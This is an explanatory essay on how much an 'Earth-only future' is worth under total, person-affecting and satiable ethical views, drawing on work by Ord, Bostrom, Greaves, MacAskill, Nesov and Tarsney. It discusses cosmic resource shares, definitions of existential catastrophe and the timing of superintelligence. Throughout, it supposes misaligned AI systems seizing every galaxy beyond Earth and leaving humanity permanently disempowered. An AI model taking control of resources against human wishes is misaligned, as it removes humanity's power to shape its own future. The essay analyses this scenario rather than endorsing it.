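# The value of a future in which humanity keeps Earth but loses the rest of the universe

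## What humanity would keep and what it would lose

An Earth-only future is one in which humanity survives and permanently controls Earth, or at most the solar system, and nothing beyond it. The idea comes up in discussions of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. Most of those discussions concern two outcomes, that such AI kills everyone or that humanity stays in charge of it and eventually spreads through the universe with its help. An Earth-only future falls between the two, because people go on living, perhaps very well, but something else takes the rest of the universe. How good that would be depends more on ethics than on technology, and estimates of its value under competing ethical views differ by a factor of more than a billion billion.

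In one possible scenario, some decades from now, companies build AI systems far more capable than any person, and the systems turn out to be misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from those their makers, or humanity at large, would endorse. But the systems give a little weight to human welfare, enough to leave Earth to the people living there and to help them when doing so takes almost no resources. Ten billion people go on living on Earth. Medicine can prevent or cure most diseases, many people live for centuries, nobody is poor, and governments still answer to voters. Meanwhile, machines under the AI systems' control set out for other stars and later for other galaxies, and they keep whatever they reach. Humans will never settle any of those places, and nothing anyone on Earth does can change this.

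The expansion would not need much energy. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates what it would take to launch self-copying probes towards every galaxy they could reach. The design that uses the most energy needs about six hours of the Sun's output, collected by a swarm of mirrors and generators made from the planet Mercury. The probes would travel for millions or billions of years, but once the swarm exists, the launches that decide who gets which galaxies could be finished within hours.

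### How small the share is

What humanity loses in this case is nearly all of its cosmic endowment, that is, all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. The endowment is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating, so sufficiently distant galaxies recede too fast for anything from here to catch up. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates where the limit lies under the standard cosmological model. A flash of light that leaves Earth today will eventually arrive at any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light years, and at none beyond. He proposes the name "affectable universe" for that sphere, which contains less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe. (If dark energy behaves very differently from what the model assumes, the limit may not hold.)

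Light is a convenient measure for comparing a planet with such a sphere. Earth is 150 million kilometres from the Sun and catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. The Sun is one of roughly 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, and the affectable universe holds about 20 billion galaxies, a figure that appears both in Ord's work and in Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025).

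The Milky Way is one part in 20 billion of the whole, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Dividing that by 10¹¹ stars gives the Sun's share, 5 × 10⁻²². Multiplying by the fraction of sunlight that reaches Earth gives Earth's share, 2 × 10⁻³¹.

A humanity confined to Earth has only the sunlight that falls on Earth. A humanity that holds the whole solar system could surround the Sun with collectors and use about 2.2 billion times as much, so the phrase "Earth, or at most the solar system" covers a much wider range than it seems to. For comparison, even a civilisation that held the Milky Way, with its hundred billion stars, would have only one part in 20 billion of what it might have had.

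Ord also lists the power available at each of these sizes, which gives a second way to estimate the shares. Sunlight delivers 2 × 10¹⁷ watts to Earth. The Sun puts out 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the Milky Way 4 × 10³⁷ and the affectable universe 4 × 10⁴⁶. Dividing each of the first three by the last gives shares about twenty times larger than the ones from counting stars and galaxies. The whole discrepancy arises in the step from the Milky Way to the affectable universe, which contains 20 billion galaxies but puts out only as much starlight as one billion Milky Ways, presumably because most of those galaxies are smaller and dimmer than ours. Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues (2005) support the lower figures. In *A Map of the Universe*, they estimate that radio signals from Earth will only ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which makes the Sun's share about 5 × 10⁻²².

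| What humanity keeps | Share, counting 20 billion galaxies | Share, from Ord's power figures | Share, counting 4 billion galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight falling on Earth | 2 × 10⁻³¹ | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| The Sun's whole output | 5 × 10⁻²² | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| The Milky Way | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The last column is there because not everyone starts from 20 billion galaxies. Nesov (2025), in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, gives about 4 billion, citing Armstrong and Sandberg. Ord calculates how far light can get, while Armstrong and Sandberg calculate how far a probe gets if it leaves at 99% of the speed of light and then coasts, losing speed relative to the galaxies around it as space expands. Such a probe gets about 13 billion light years out instead of 16.5 billion, which roughly halves the volume. They also count only "bright" galaxies,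 and their density of galaxies is a little under half of Ord's. Together, these differences explain the gap. A probe launched at 80% of light speed could reach only 762 million galaxies, and one launched at 50% could reach 116 million.

The choice hardly matters for judging an Earth-only future, since counting a fifth as many galaxies makes humanity's share only five times larger. Measuring matter instead of light changes the result more. Ord points out that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, so a civilisation that learned to turn matter into energy more efficiently might care most about mass. On his figures, Earth holds about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ of the matter in the affectable universe, which is a thousand times its share of the light but still negligible. Cosmic expansion carries about three galaxies a year permanently out of reach, so humanity already loses far more each year than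 an Earth-only future would leave it.

A tiny share can still be a large amount. Humanity currently controls about 12 trillion watts, by Ord's estimate, and Earth receives more than 10,000 times that in sunlight.

### Putting a value on a future

Moorhouse and MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, use gambles to compare the value of different futures. They assign 0 to extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. They assign 1 to the best feasible future, the one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well (at the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, on a well-informed estimate of the odds). Any other future is worth *p* if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise.

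If an ethical view holds that a future is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction, that future is worth 0.5 on that view. If the view would still favour the lottery when its chance of the best future was only one in a million, the future is worth less than 0.000001. These numbers don't measure how pleasant a future would be to live in. People in a future worth 0.01 might be happier than anyone alive today, and the score would be low only because the view rates another possible future far higher.

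The scale also works only for ethical views that can rank any two prospects, have no circular rankings, and satisfy continuity and independence, two more technical conditions from expected utility theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some reasonable views don't meet these conditions, for instance because on those views certain pairs of outcomes can't be compared.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can choose among many groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill let people live "on Earth or beyond if they choose", but later treat the society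 as fitting within the solar system. It can therefore represent an Earth-only future that goes about as well as most people would think to ask for. Energy would be no obstacle, because 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth would give each person about 20 kilowatts, more than ten times the present average.

Three families of ethical views disagree about what such a future is worth.

On the total view, an outcome is as good as the sum of the wellbeing in it. A civilisation with the whole cosmic endowment could contain vastly more wellbeing than one planet or one star can support, so common-sense utopia has almost no value by comparison.

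On person-affecting views, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, usually someone who exists or will exist whatever anyone chooses. The people who might have lived around other stars would never exist, so they would lose nothing. The value of an Earth-only future then depends on how it affects the people who exist regardless.

On satiable views, value approaches a ceiling, so further resources add less and less. If one flourishing planet already provides most of that maximum value, losing the rest of the universe would forfeit little.

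In an illustrative table, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 on an unbounded view such as the total view and 0.8 on views with a ceiling on value. Neither number is an estimate, and the 0.0001 stands for "tiny but positive". If value on the total view were strictly proportional to share of starlight, a solar-system utopia would score about 5 × 10⁻²². On the total view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this preference can seem fanatical. On a view that values the utopia at 0.8, the guaranteed utopia is better than even a 79% chance of the best feasible future.

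The very low score also depends on the assumption that nobody else would put the remaining galaxies to extremely good use. Moorhouse and MacAskill include this condition when they say that an ideal society across the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value on such a view. In an Earth-only future, a misaligned AI has those galaxies, and whether it does anything worthwhile with them is a separate question.

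Extinction is fixed at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 for every theory only by convention, so 0.8 and 0.0001 are not measurements on a common scale. Averaging the scores across theories treats each theory as having the same amount at stake between those two points, a choice Moorhouse and MacAskill call arbitrary.

### Survival, disempowerment and catastrophe

Nesov calls humanity's position in such a future "permanent disempowerment", meaning that humanity survives with only a tiny share of resources and no prospect of gaining more. He considers this a likely result of the current course of AI development, but says explicitly that it need not involve any hardship within the share humanity gets. Unlike a poor country today, which can grow rich through trade or invention, a civilisation with one planet in a universe where others hold all the remaining matter cannot grow past what its planet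 supports, however good its technology becomes. Nesov adds that matter also limits how far any individual mind can develop, and that a small reserve will run down once the stars have burnt out.

Humanity can therefore survive and still be permanently disempowered, because disempowerment is about what people control and could ever come to control, not whether they exist. A person in the concrete case might live for three hundred years without disempowerment ever affecting her plans.

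It is harder to say whether this world has suffered an existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) compares the definitions in use. Nick Bostrom's, from 2013, covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and also the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An event could meet either definition without killing anyone. A humanity that could have settled billions of galaxies and now cannot leave its own star seems to have lost nearly all of its potential. Bostrom argued in 2003 that leaving stars unused means forgoing an astronomical number of lives.

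How much potential is lost, however, depends on what "humanity" means. An AI that people built on Earth is Earth-originating intelligent life, and according to Greaves, Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for roughly that broader category. If the AI filled its galaxies with beings whose lives went well, one could argue that humanity's potential had been fulfilled, though not by humans. Greaves accepts that, from an impartial standpoint, replacement by another kind of entity need not be a catastrophe if the newcomers share the intelligence and sentience that make humans special, or even if they merely create large numbers of other beings with high welfare. Nesov uses a narrower definition, under which an alien AI belongs to the future of humanity only if humanity, on reflection, would endorse it as a good part of that future. On this reading, the Earth-only future is a near-total loss of potential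 whatever the AI does elsewhere.

"Potential" is hard to define. If it means the value of the best future that remains possible, then humanity on Earth would keep its full potential as long as it had a 1% chance of one day winning back the galaxies. That seems wrong, since the loss would be 99% certain to last. Greaves makes the same point with a global dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling, and concludes that the definition of existential catastrophe should take account of probabilities. The definition she works towards counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, meaning the average value of the ways things could go, weighted by how likely they are.

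On the 0-to-1 scale this becomes a simple test. Let *E* be the expected value of the future just before the event. Extinction would bring the value down to 0, so *E* is also everything there is to lose. An event that leaves humanity with a future worth *p* removes *E* − *p*, and it counts as a catastrophe if that is more than a fraction α of *E*, or in other words if

*p* < (1 − α)*E*.

Greaves suggests 90% for α and would also accept 50%. On the total view, the solar system is worth about 5 × 10⁻²², assuming the other galaxies go to waste, so the event counts as an existential catastrophe unless humanity's prospects were already almost worthless. On a satiable view that gives the Earth-only future 0.8, the event cannot count as one, because with α at 50% or more, the remaining value would have to be 0.5 or less. The event could even be what Greaves calls an existential eucatastrophe, which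 raises expected value by about as much as there was before, or by more. For example, if the danger of extinction had previously held *E* down to 0.4, a secure Earth-only future would double it.

Person-affecting views fit the test less easily. Greaves uses the badness of premature extinction as her benchmark for what counts as catastrophic, and she notes that it is unclear how bad extinction would be on a person-affecting view. Someone who holds such a view can still regard some futures, such as a lasting tyranny, as disasters, but needs another benchmark.

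A humanity that never got round to leaving the solar system would be in a different position from one that an AI had confined there, even if both ended up with the same single star. Greaves observes that one might decline to call the first a catastrophe because a failure ever to settle space is not an event, whereas something that made settlement far less likely could qualify. An AI's seizure of the other stars is clearly an event. In another of her cases, a dictatorship locks itself in permanently while its subjects keep hoping to overthrow it. Greaves is inclined to say that the catastrophe occurs at the takeover and that the later discovery is only evidence of it. An AI could likewise seize the other stars long before anyone noticed, and people on Earth could spend generations planning voyages to them.

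## The total view: almost all value is lost

The case for the total view starts from the idea that a happy life makes the world better because of what it contains for the person living it, such as friendship, discovery or enjoyment. None of that depends on how many other happy people there are. Suppose that two flourishing planets are so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them. It would be odd if the lives on one were worth less because the other existed. Philosophers call this principle separability, meaning that the value of what we do does not depend on people or places we cannot affect. If that is right, a second planet of happy people adds as much value as the first, and so does the billionth. A future confined to one planet or one star would then lack almost all the value that a civilisation spread over billions of galaxies could have contained.

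Nobody on Earth would feel the loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if a larger society does not make its existing members better off, most people would not want one or see its absence as a moral failing. Defenders of the total view therefore give little weight to how close to ideal an Earth-only future sounds. People also struggle to imagine the difference between a hundred billion happy people and a hundred billion times as many.

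### From stars to lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives are at stake in just the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He put the number of stars there at about 10¹³. A planet-sized computer running on one star's resources might perform 10⁴² operations a second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ or fewer. That would be enough for 10²⁵ simulated minds per star, or 10³⁸ across the supercluster at any one time. If a life lasts about a century, 10³⁸ potential lives are lost for every century the stars go unused, or roughly 10²⁹ a second.

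That figure is relevant only if simulated minds can have experiences, so Bostrom also gives an estimate for biological humans. If an average star could sustain ten billion of them, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and the loss would still exceed ten trillion lives a second. On either assumption, a humanity with one star has one part in 10¹³ of the supercluster. If Earth held ten billion biological people and the supercluster could have been full of digital minds, the fraction would be 10⁻²⁸.

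Bostrom wrote about delayed expansion, and he argues that a total utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed, although his figures seem to recommend expanding as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so waiting ten million years before settling them would lose around 1% of the total. Reducing the risk of never settling them by one percentage point would therefore justify an even longer delay. An Earth-only future is astronomical waste in a later sense of the term. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry notes that later authors mostly use it for expansion that fails or goes wrong, rather than expansion that comes late.

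The argument allows relationships, character and beauty to matter as well as pleasure, provided that a person's welfare counts no less because many others are also happy or because it comes later. Bostrom thinks even these conditions can be relaxed. Someone who values diversity, which becomes harder to add to as the population grows, could still reach much the same conclusion if some other significant part of the good keeps increasing as more people live.

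### How many lives each future could hold

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares futures of different sizes. Its figures come from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold*, which estimates how long a civilisation might last in each setting and how many lives it could support per century. The last column below shows each total divided by the Earth total of the same kind.

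| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives | Multiple of Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, biological | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| Solar system, biological | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ | 10¹³ |
| Milky Way, biological | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ | 10²² |
| Earth, digital | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| Solar system, digital | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ | 10¹² |
| Milky Way, digital | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ | 10²⁷ |

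Expanding from the solar system to the Milky Way multiplies the number of lives by a billion if they are biological and by 10¹⁵ if they are digital. Digital minds multiply Earth's total by 10,000, but an Earth full of them would still hold a billionth as many lives as a solar system of biological people.

The table somewhat understates how many lives a secure Earth could support. Its Earth rows are based on humanity lasting a million years, in line with other mammal species, but in an Earth-only future humanity keeps the planet permanently. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that Earth will stay habitable for around a billion years. At ten billion lives per century, that makes 10¹⁷ lives instead of 10¹⁴. The solar system would then hold ten billion times as many biological lives as Earth, instead of ten trillion times.

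Greaves and MacAskill also show why doubts about space settlement hardly change what the total view implies. The expected number of future lives depends almost entirely on the largest scenario that has any real chance. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10³² expected lives, 10¹⁸ times as many as the table gives for biological humans on Earth, even if that Earth scenario is certain. So on the total view, even someone who is 99.99% sure that people will never settle the galaxy should conclude that an AI that rules out settlement has destroyed nearly all the expected value of the future.

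### Nearly all the resources, and their best use

The total view is the main example of a linear view, on which the greatest achievable value rises in proportion to resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that on any linear view, reaching even half the value of the best feasible future requires using most of the reachable galaxies, and using them in close to the best possible way. If every parcel of matter and energy contributes to value independently, some arrangement must yield the most value per unit, and the ideal future repeats that arrangement as many times as possible. That arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

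Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most other arrangements to be much worse than the best one. Part of their evidence is how unequal experiences already are. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though they suspect he was exaggerating. In a preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is thin evidence about what minds very different from ours could experience, but it is some reason to doubt that all happy worlds are about equally good.

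An Earth-only future cannot make up for having so few resources by using them well. A perfect solar system would score about 5 × 10⁻²² on the 0-to-1 scale. A civilisation that held every galaxy but got only a billionth of the possible value out of each would score 10⁻⁹, or two trillion times as much. The Earth-only future would be better only if the larger civilisation produced almost nothing of value or did more harm than good.

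Critical-level views make that reversal easier. On these views, a life adds value only by as much as its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level makes the world worse even if the person is content. Suppose the level is 50 and people on Earth live at 100, so each adds 50. A person at 51 in another galaxy adds only 1, but there could be 10²² times as many such people, so together they would still add far more than everyone on Earth. A person at 40, however, subtracts 10, and a universe full of such people would be far worse than a flourishing Earth alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a future of happy but very short-lived digital beings might have negative value for this reason. None of this raises the score of an Earth-only future by much, because the best feasible future would contain lives well above the critical level and still have nearly all the resources.

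### What a total utilitarian would gamble

A future's score is its total wellbeing as a fraction of the best future's. A total utilitarian who ranks gambles by expected total wellbeing would trade a guaranteed future for a gamble between the best future and extinction if the chance of the best future is higher than the guaranteed future's score. The thresholds below come from two ways of estimating that score. One uses shares of starlight. The other uses the numbers of lives in Greaves and MacAskill's table and also assumes, beyond the table, that each of 20 billion galaxies could support as many lives as the Milky Way. Both assume that the galaxies would produce nothing of value if humanity lost them.

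| Guaranteed future | Threshold by starlight | By biological lives | By digital lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 2 × 10⁻³¹ | 5 × 10⁻³³ | 5 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Solar system | 5 × 10⁻²² | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Milky Way | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Suppose humanity gets the best feasible future if a fair coin lands heads a set number of times in a row, and dies out at the first tail. On the starlight figures, a total utilitarian would give up a guaranteed galaxy for this gamble if winning took up to 34 heads, the solar system if it took up to 70, and Earth if it took up to 101. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, the alternative to a guaranteed common-sense utopia is a 0.001% chance of the best future, which is 2 × 10¹⁶ times higher than she would need to take the gamble.

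Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that even futures far short of the best could be wonderful in absolute terms. Total utilitarians also have strong reason to prefer such a future to extinction. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that if only 10¹⁴ lives lie ahead, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

### How much depends on leaving Earth

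Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the claim that what matters most about our choices now is how they affect the far future. They test it by comparing what $100 can do for the far future with the roughly 0.025 lives it saves when spent on malaria bednets. In their estimates for a future with only 10¹⁴ lives, as on an Earth with no digital minds and no space settlement, $100 yields 0.00003 lives when spent on detecting asteroids and 0.02 when spent on preventing pandemics, both less than bednets. Spending it on AI risk still yields 100 lives, but they admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports their assumptions about what such work achieves. With 10²⁴ expected lives, a number that depends on space settlement, all three save far more lives per $100 than bednets.

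Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines the same dependence more carefully by allowing for the possibility that the effects of our actions fade. In his working example, a philanthropist can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries, which yields 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (a year of healthy life counts as one), or on making it slightly more likely that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years. Tarsney deliberately assumes that the second option achieves very little. If all human labour over the next millennium could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, $1 million would raise it by *p* = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

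Even a successful intervention stops making a difference at some point. Civilisation might die out later anyway, or, had humanity gone extinct, another species or an alien civilisation might eventually have taken its place. Tarsney treats both as "nullifying events" that occur at an average rate of *r* per year, so the chance that none has happened by year *t* is *e*⁻ʳᵗ. In his model of space settlement, the expected value of the intervention is

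*p* ∫ [*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ*n*(*t*)] *e*⁻ʳᵗ d*t*,

where *v*ₑ is the value that Earth produces each year, *v*ₛ is the yearly value per settled star, and *n*(*t*) is the number of stars that settlers have reached. They spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so that number grows roughly with the cube of time. Tarsney assumes that an average star supports 300 million people and that Earth goes on much as it is today.

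In his other model, humanity stays on Earth. This model omits the term for other stars and ends after 500 million years, when the Sun may make Earth uninhabitable. Unless *r* is tiny, the expected value is about *pv*ₑ/*r*. The table compares the two models, with the value of the public health programme set to 1.

| Average time between nullifying events | With settlement | On Earth only | Ratio |
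|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.23 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | about 1 |
| 1,000 years | 0.00034 | 0.000012 | 29 |
| 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.00012 | 28,000 |
| 1 million years | 47 million | 0.012 | 4 billion |
| 100 million years | 4.4 trillion | 1.2 | 3.7 trillion |

If humanity settles space, the far-future option beats public health if *r* is below 0.000135, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, *r* must be below 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney considers this threshold extremely demanding, because the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might alone exceed it. Even with no nullifying events, the far-future option would be only six times as good as public health if humanity stayed on Earth.

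The ratios don't depend on how much the money achieves, because *p* cancels out, so they give a fairly clean measure of how much of the expected value comes from other stars. That share depends on how stable civilisation is. With one nullifying event per century, settlement adds about 2%, since civilisation can reach few stars before the next event. With one every 10,000 years, settlement accounts for more than 99.99%. Tarsney is reasonably confident that *r* is below one in a hundred per year, and sees no clear reason to exclude values of *r* so small that nullifying events wouldn't matter over the lifetime of the stars. So the claim that an Earth-only future loses almost all expected value needs an ethical view and also an assumption about stability, though the assumption doesn't have to be very strong.

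Reaching the threshold for settlement also doesn't require distant galaxies. At a rate of one event every 7,400 years, 99% of the value arrives within about 74,000 years. By then, settlers moving at a tenth of light speed have travelled only about 7,400 light years and reached a small part of the Milky Way.

Tarsney's assumptions are harsh, and relaxing them also strengthens the case for protecting a future on Earth. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion improvement in the odds of survival, and the solar system eventually produced a hundred times as much value as Earth does now, the far-future option would be better even without settlement, as long as *r* stayed below 0.006 per year. Tarsney calls that entirely realistic. On the total view, protecting a future on Earth can therefore be an excellent use of money, even though that future is worth almost nothing compared with the best one.

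### The charge of fanaticism

Many people take the gamble above as a reason to reject the total view. A guaranteed future on Earth would give billions of people long, free and happy lives, and a total utilitarian would trade it for a lottery that kills everyone unless a coin lands heads a hundred times in a row. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a minuscule chance of an enormous good override a certain and very large one. Another worry is practical. Nobody can estimate a probability of 10⁻²², and a mistake in the reasoning is far more likely than that.

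Tarsney finds the same feature in the everyday case for longtermism. Once he allows for uncertainty, small chances of very good scenarios push the expected value of the far-future option well above that of public health. For instance, that option is worth about 47 times as much even if humanity has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling space and, given that it does, there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events come at most once per million years. But this advantage may depend on assumptions whose joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸ or less. On more optimistic estimates, that probability could be 10⁻⁸ or more, and Tarsney warns against taking either number too literally.

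The essay *strong longtermism is simply correct* argues that disputing the size of the future is not a promising way to resist strong longtermism, because even a one-in-10¹⁶ credence in a future with 10⁵⁶ people gives 10⁴⁰ expected people.

A better defence builds up to the gamble in small steps. The first step is to trade a guaranteed flourishing solar system for an 85% chance of two. Many people would take that trade if extinction were not the alternative, and a total utilitarian takes it regardless, because the expected number of flourishing systems rises by 70%. Each later trade again doubles the number of systems and multiplies the chance of getting them by 0.85. It takes about 71 doublings to get from one star to the whole affectable universe, so anyone who accepts every trade has swapped a guaranteed solar system for about a 0.001% chance of everything, the gamble that seemed fanatical.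 To avoid it, one has to refuse one of the trades and explain why doubling the number of happy worlds was worth the risk before but no longer is. Someone who thinks value has a ceiling can explain this, but someone who holds the total view can't. Defenders of the total view say they shouldn't have to, because the people on the additional worlds would be just as happy as those on the first.

I think this defence is weakest at the first trade. Most people would refuse to take a 15% risk of killing everyone to gain a second solar system, and they could refuse without being confused about large numbers.

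Someone can refuse the gamble and still hold that two flourishing systems are twice as good as one, because the total view by itself only ranks outcomes. The willingness to gamble comes from a further rule, that the best prospect is the one with the highest expected total.

Tarsney describes a weaker rule, which he developed in 2020. It forbids an option only if some alternative offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. The rule applies to the value of the whole universe, and a total utilitarian should be very unsure of that value because nobody knows how much happiness or suffering exists elsewhere. The total is therefore uncertain even if she chooses a sure thing over a long shot. Roughly, the rule requires the long shot only when its probability exceeds the value of the sure thing divided by the spread of her uncertainty (the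 width of its middle half). If the sure thing is worth 10¹⁴ happy lives and the spread is 10²⁰, she has to gamble when the chance of the best future is above one in a million. Below that, she may usually keep Earth. A wider spread would require her to gamble at lower probabilities, and Tarsney leaves open how wide it should be.

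## Person-affecting views: people alive today may lose little

Someone who holds a person-affecting view has a simpler reason to turn down the gamble and keep Earth. The gamble puts everyone alive at risk for the sake of people who don't exist, and who won't miss anything if nobody ever creates them. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On this view, deciding not to have a child deprives nobody, however happy the child would have been.

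Caviola, Althaus and colleagues explain in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022) that this neutrality follows from a person-affecting view if an outcome can be better or worse for someone only when that person exists in both of the outcomes being compared. On this "narrow" version, the people who would have lived around other stars don't count, whether there would have been a thousand of them or 10⁴⁵. The people who count are mainly the eight billion alive today, so the loss depends mainly on what they would have gained from having more than Earth.

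### What a larger share would buy

The table assumes that eight billion people divide the available power equally and that computing grows in proportion to power. The power figures come from Ord, and the computing figures are based on Bostrom's 2003 estimates for a one-star computer and a human brain.

| What people divide | Watts per person | Multiple of today's use | Human brains each share could run | Share of possible gain if every tenfold increase counts equally |
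|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight falling on Earth | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 17,000 | 6 × 10⁵ | 13% |
| The Sun's whole output | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 40% |
| The Milky Way | 5 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 73% |
| The affectable universe | 5 × 10³⁶ | 3 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ | 100% |

Each person's equal share of the Sun's output is a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Nobody could use that much on Earth, because one person doing so would heat the planet at least as much as a 25% brighter Sun would. An equal share of the Milky Way is the output of about a dozen stars. Earth's sunlight alone would easily supply enough energy for everyone's food, housing, medicine and travel, so the larger shares would have to go to other things, such as bigger minds or structures larger than planets.

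One side of the debate holds that people need relatively few resources to satisfy their self-interested wants. Most people want good health, friends, things worth doing and plenty of time to do them, and a planet with advanced technology can provide all of that. If someone received a dozen stars, she would probably use nearly all of them to benefit other people, and on a narrow person-affecting view, the people she might create there don't count.

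This argument works only if people's wants level off. Diminishing returns alone are not enough. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. The last column of the table applies this assumption to power, starting from today's 1,500 watts per person. On this assumption, having all of Earth's sunlight would give people only about an eighth of the improvement that the whole affectable universe could give them. But the assumption comes from comparing ordinary incomes, and nobody knows whether it holds across 33 tenfold increases.

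Nesov disagrees in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He expects a superintelligence that keeps humanity around to make life as good as humanity's share of matter allows, so poor technology would not hold anyone back. But the size of that share would still limit how far minds could grow and how long they could last. Someone who hopes to live for trillions of years or become a vastly larger mind therefore has a selfish reason to want more than Earth.

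I think the limit on size is much tighter than the limit on time. The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years. If people could store its output, an equal share would last one person about 10²³ years at today's average energy use, far longer than the trillions of years in Nesov's example. Such a long life would be much harder to sustain on Earth alone, without control of the Sun or another store of fuel. But a person who wants to grow would reach the limit of her share of the Sun at about 10¹⁵ brains' worth of computing. With a whole star, she could grow eight billion times larger than that. More stars would help a single mind less because, as Nesov also mentions, signals take years to travel between them.

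Few people today want to become a mind the size of a star, but they might after a thousand years of improving themselves. Earth may be enough for nearly everyone if only their present wants count, but the loss could be large if the wants they would later develop also count.

Some people also care about what happens far away or after their deaths. Someone who has spent her life hoping that humanity will settle the galaxy might be worse off if it never does, even if she never finds out. Philosophers dispute whether unfulfilled hopes of this kind make a life go worse.

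### How much longer people might live

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates what people alive today could gain from superintelligent AI. He adopts a person-affecting view for the purpose of the analysis and sets aside digital minds, aliens and other unusual considerations. He estimates that without superintelligence, the average person would live another 40 years, roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

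If launching superintelligence carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below a third. The 97% is a break-even point for life expectancy, and Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting that much risk.

The gain comes from medicine, which doesn't require other stars. An Earth-only future could therefore give people all the benefit Bostrom counts, if the AI leaves them alive and lets them have the medicine. He observes that even a 100% chance of misaligned superintelligence might be tolerable, because a misaligned AI would not necessarily kill everyone. On his figures, launching an AI that was certain to be misaligned would still raise life expectancy if there were more than a 3% chance that it would spare everyone and provide the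 same medicine. A total utilitarian would regard the same launch as almost certain to lose nearly all of the future's potential value.

The possibility of an Earth-only future also affects how long people should wait. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the delay that gives people alive today the most expected years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the risk of extinction from launching now, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). Suppose that an AI launched now has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and that safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. If a misaligned AI always killed everyone, the best delay would be 9.4 years. If half of misaligned AIs instead left people on Earth with the same medicine, the risk of extinction would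 be 25% and the best delay would fall to 2.8 years. Bostrom's more detailed models often favour developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, when safety research on the finished system would be most productive.

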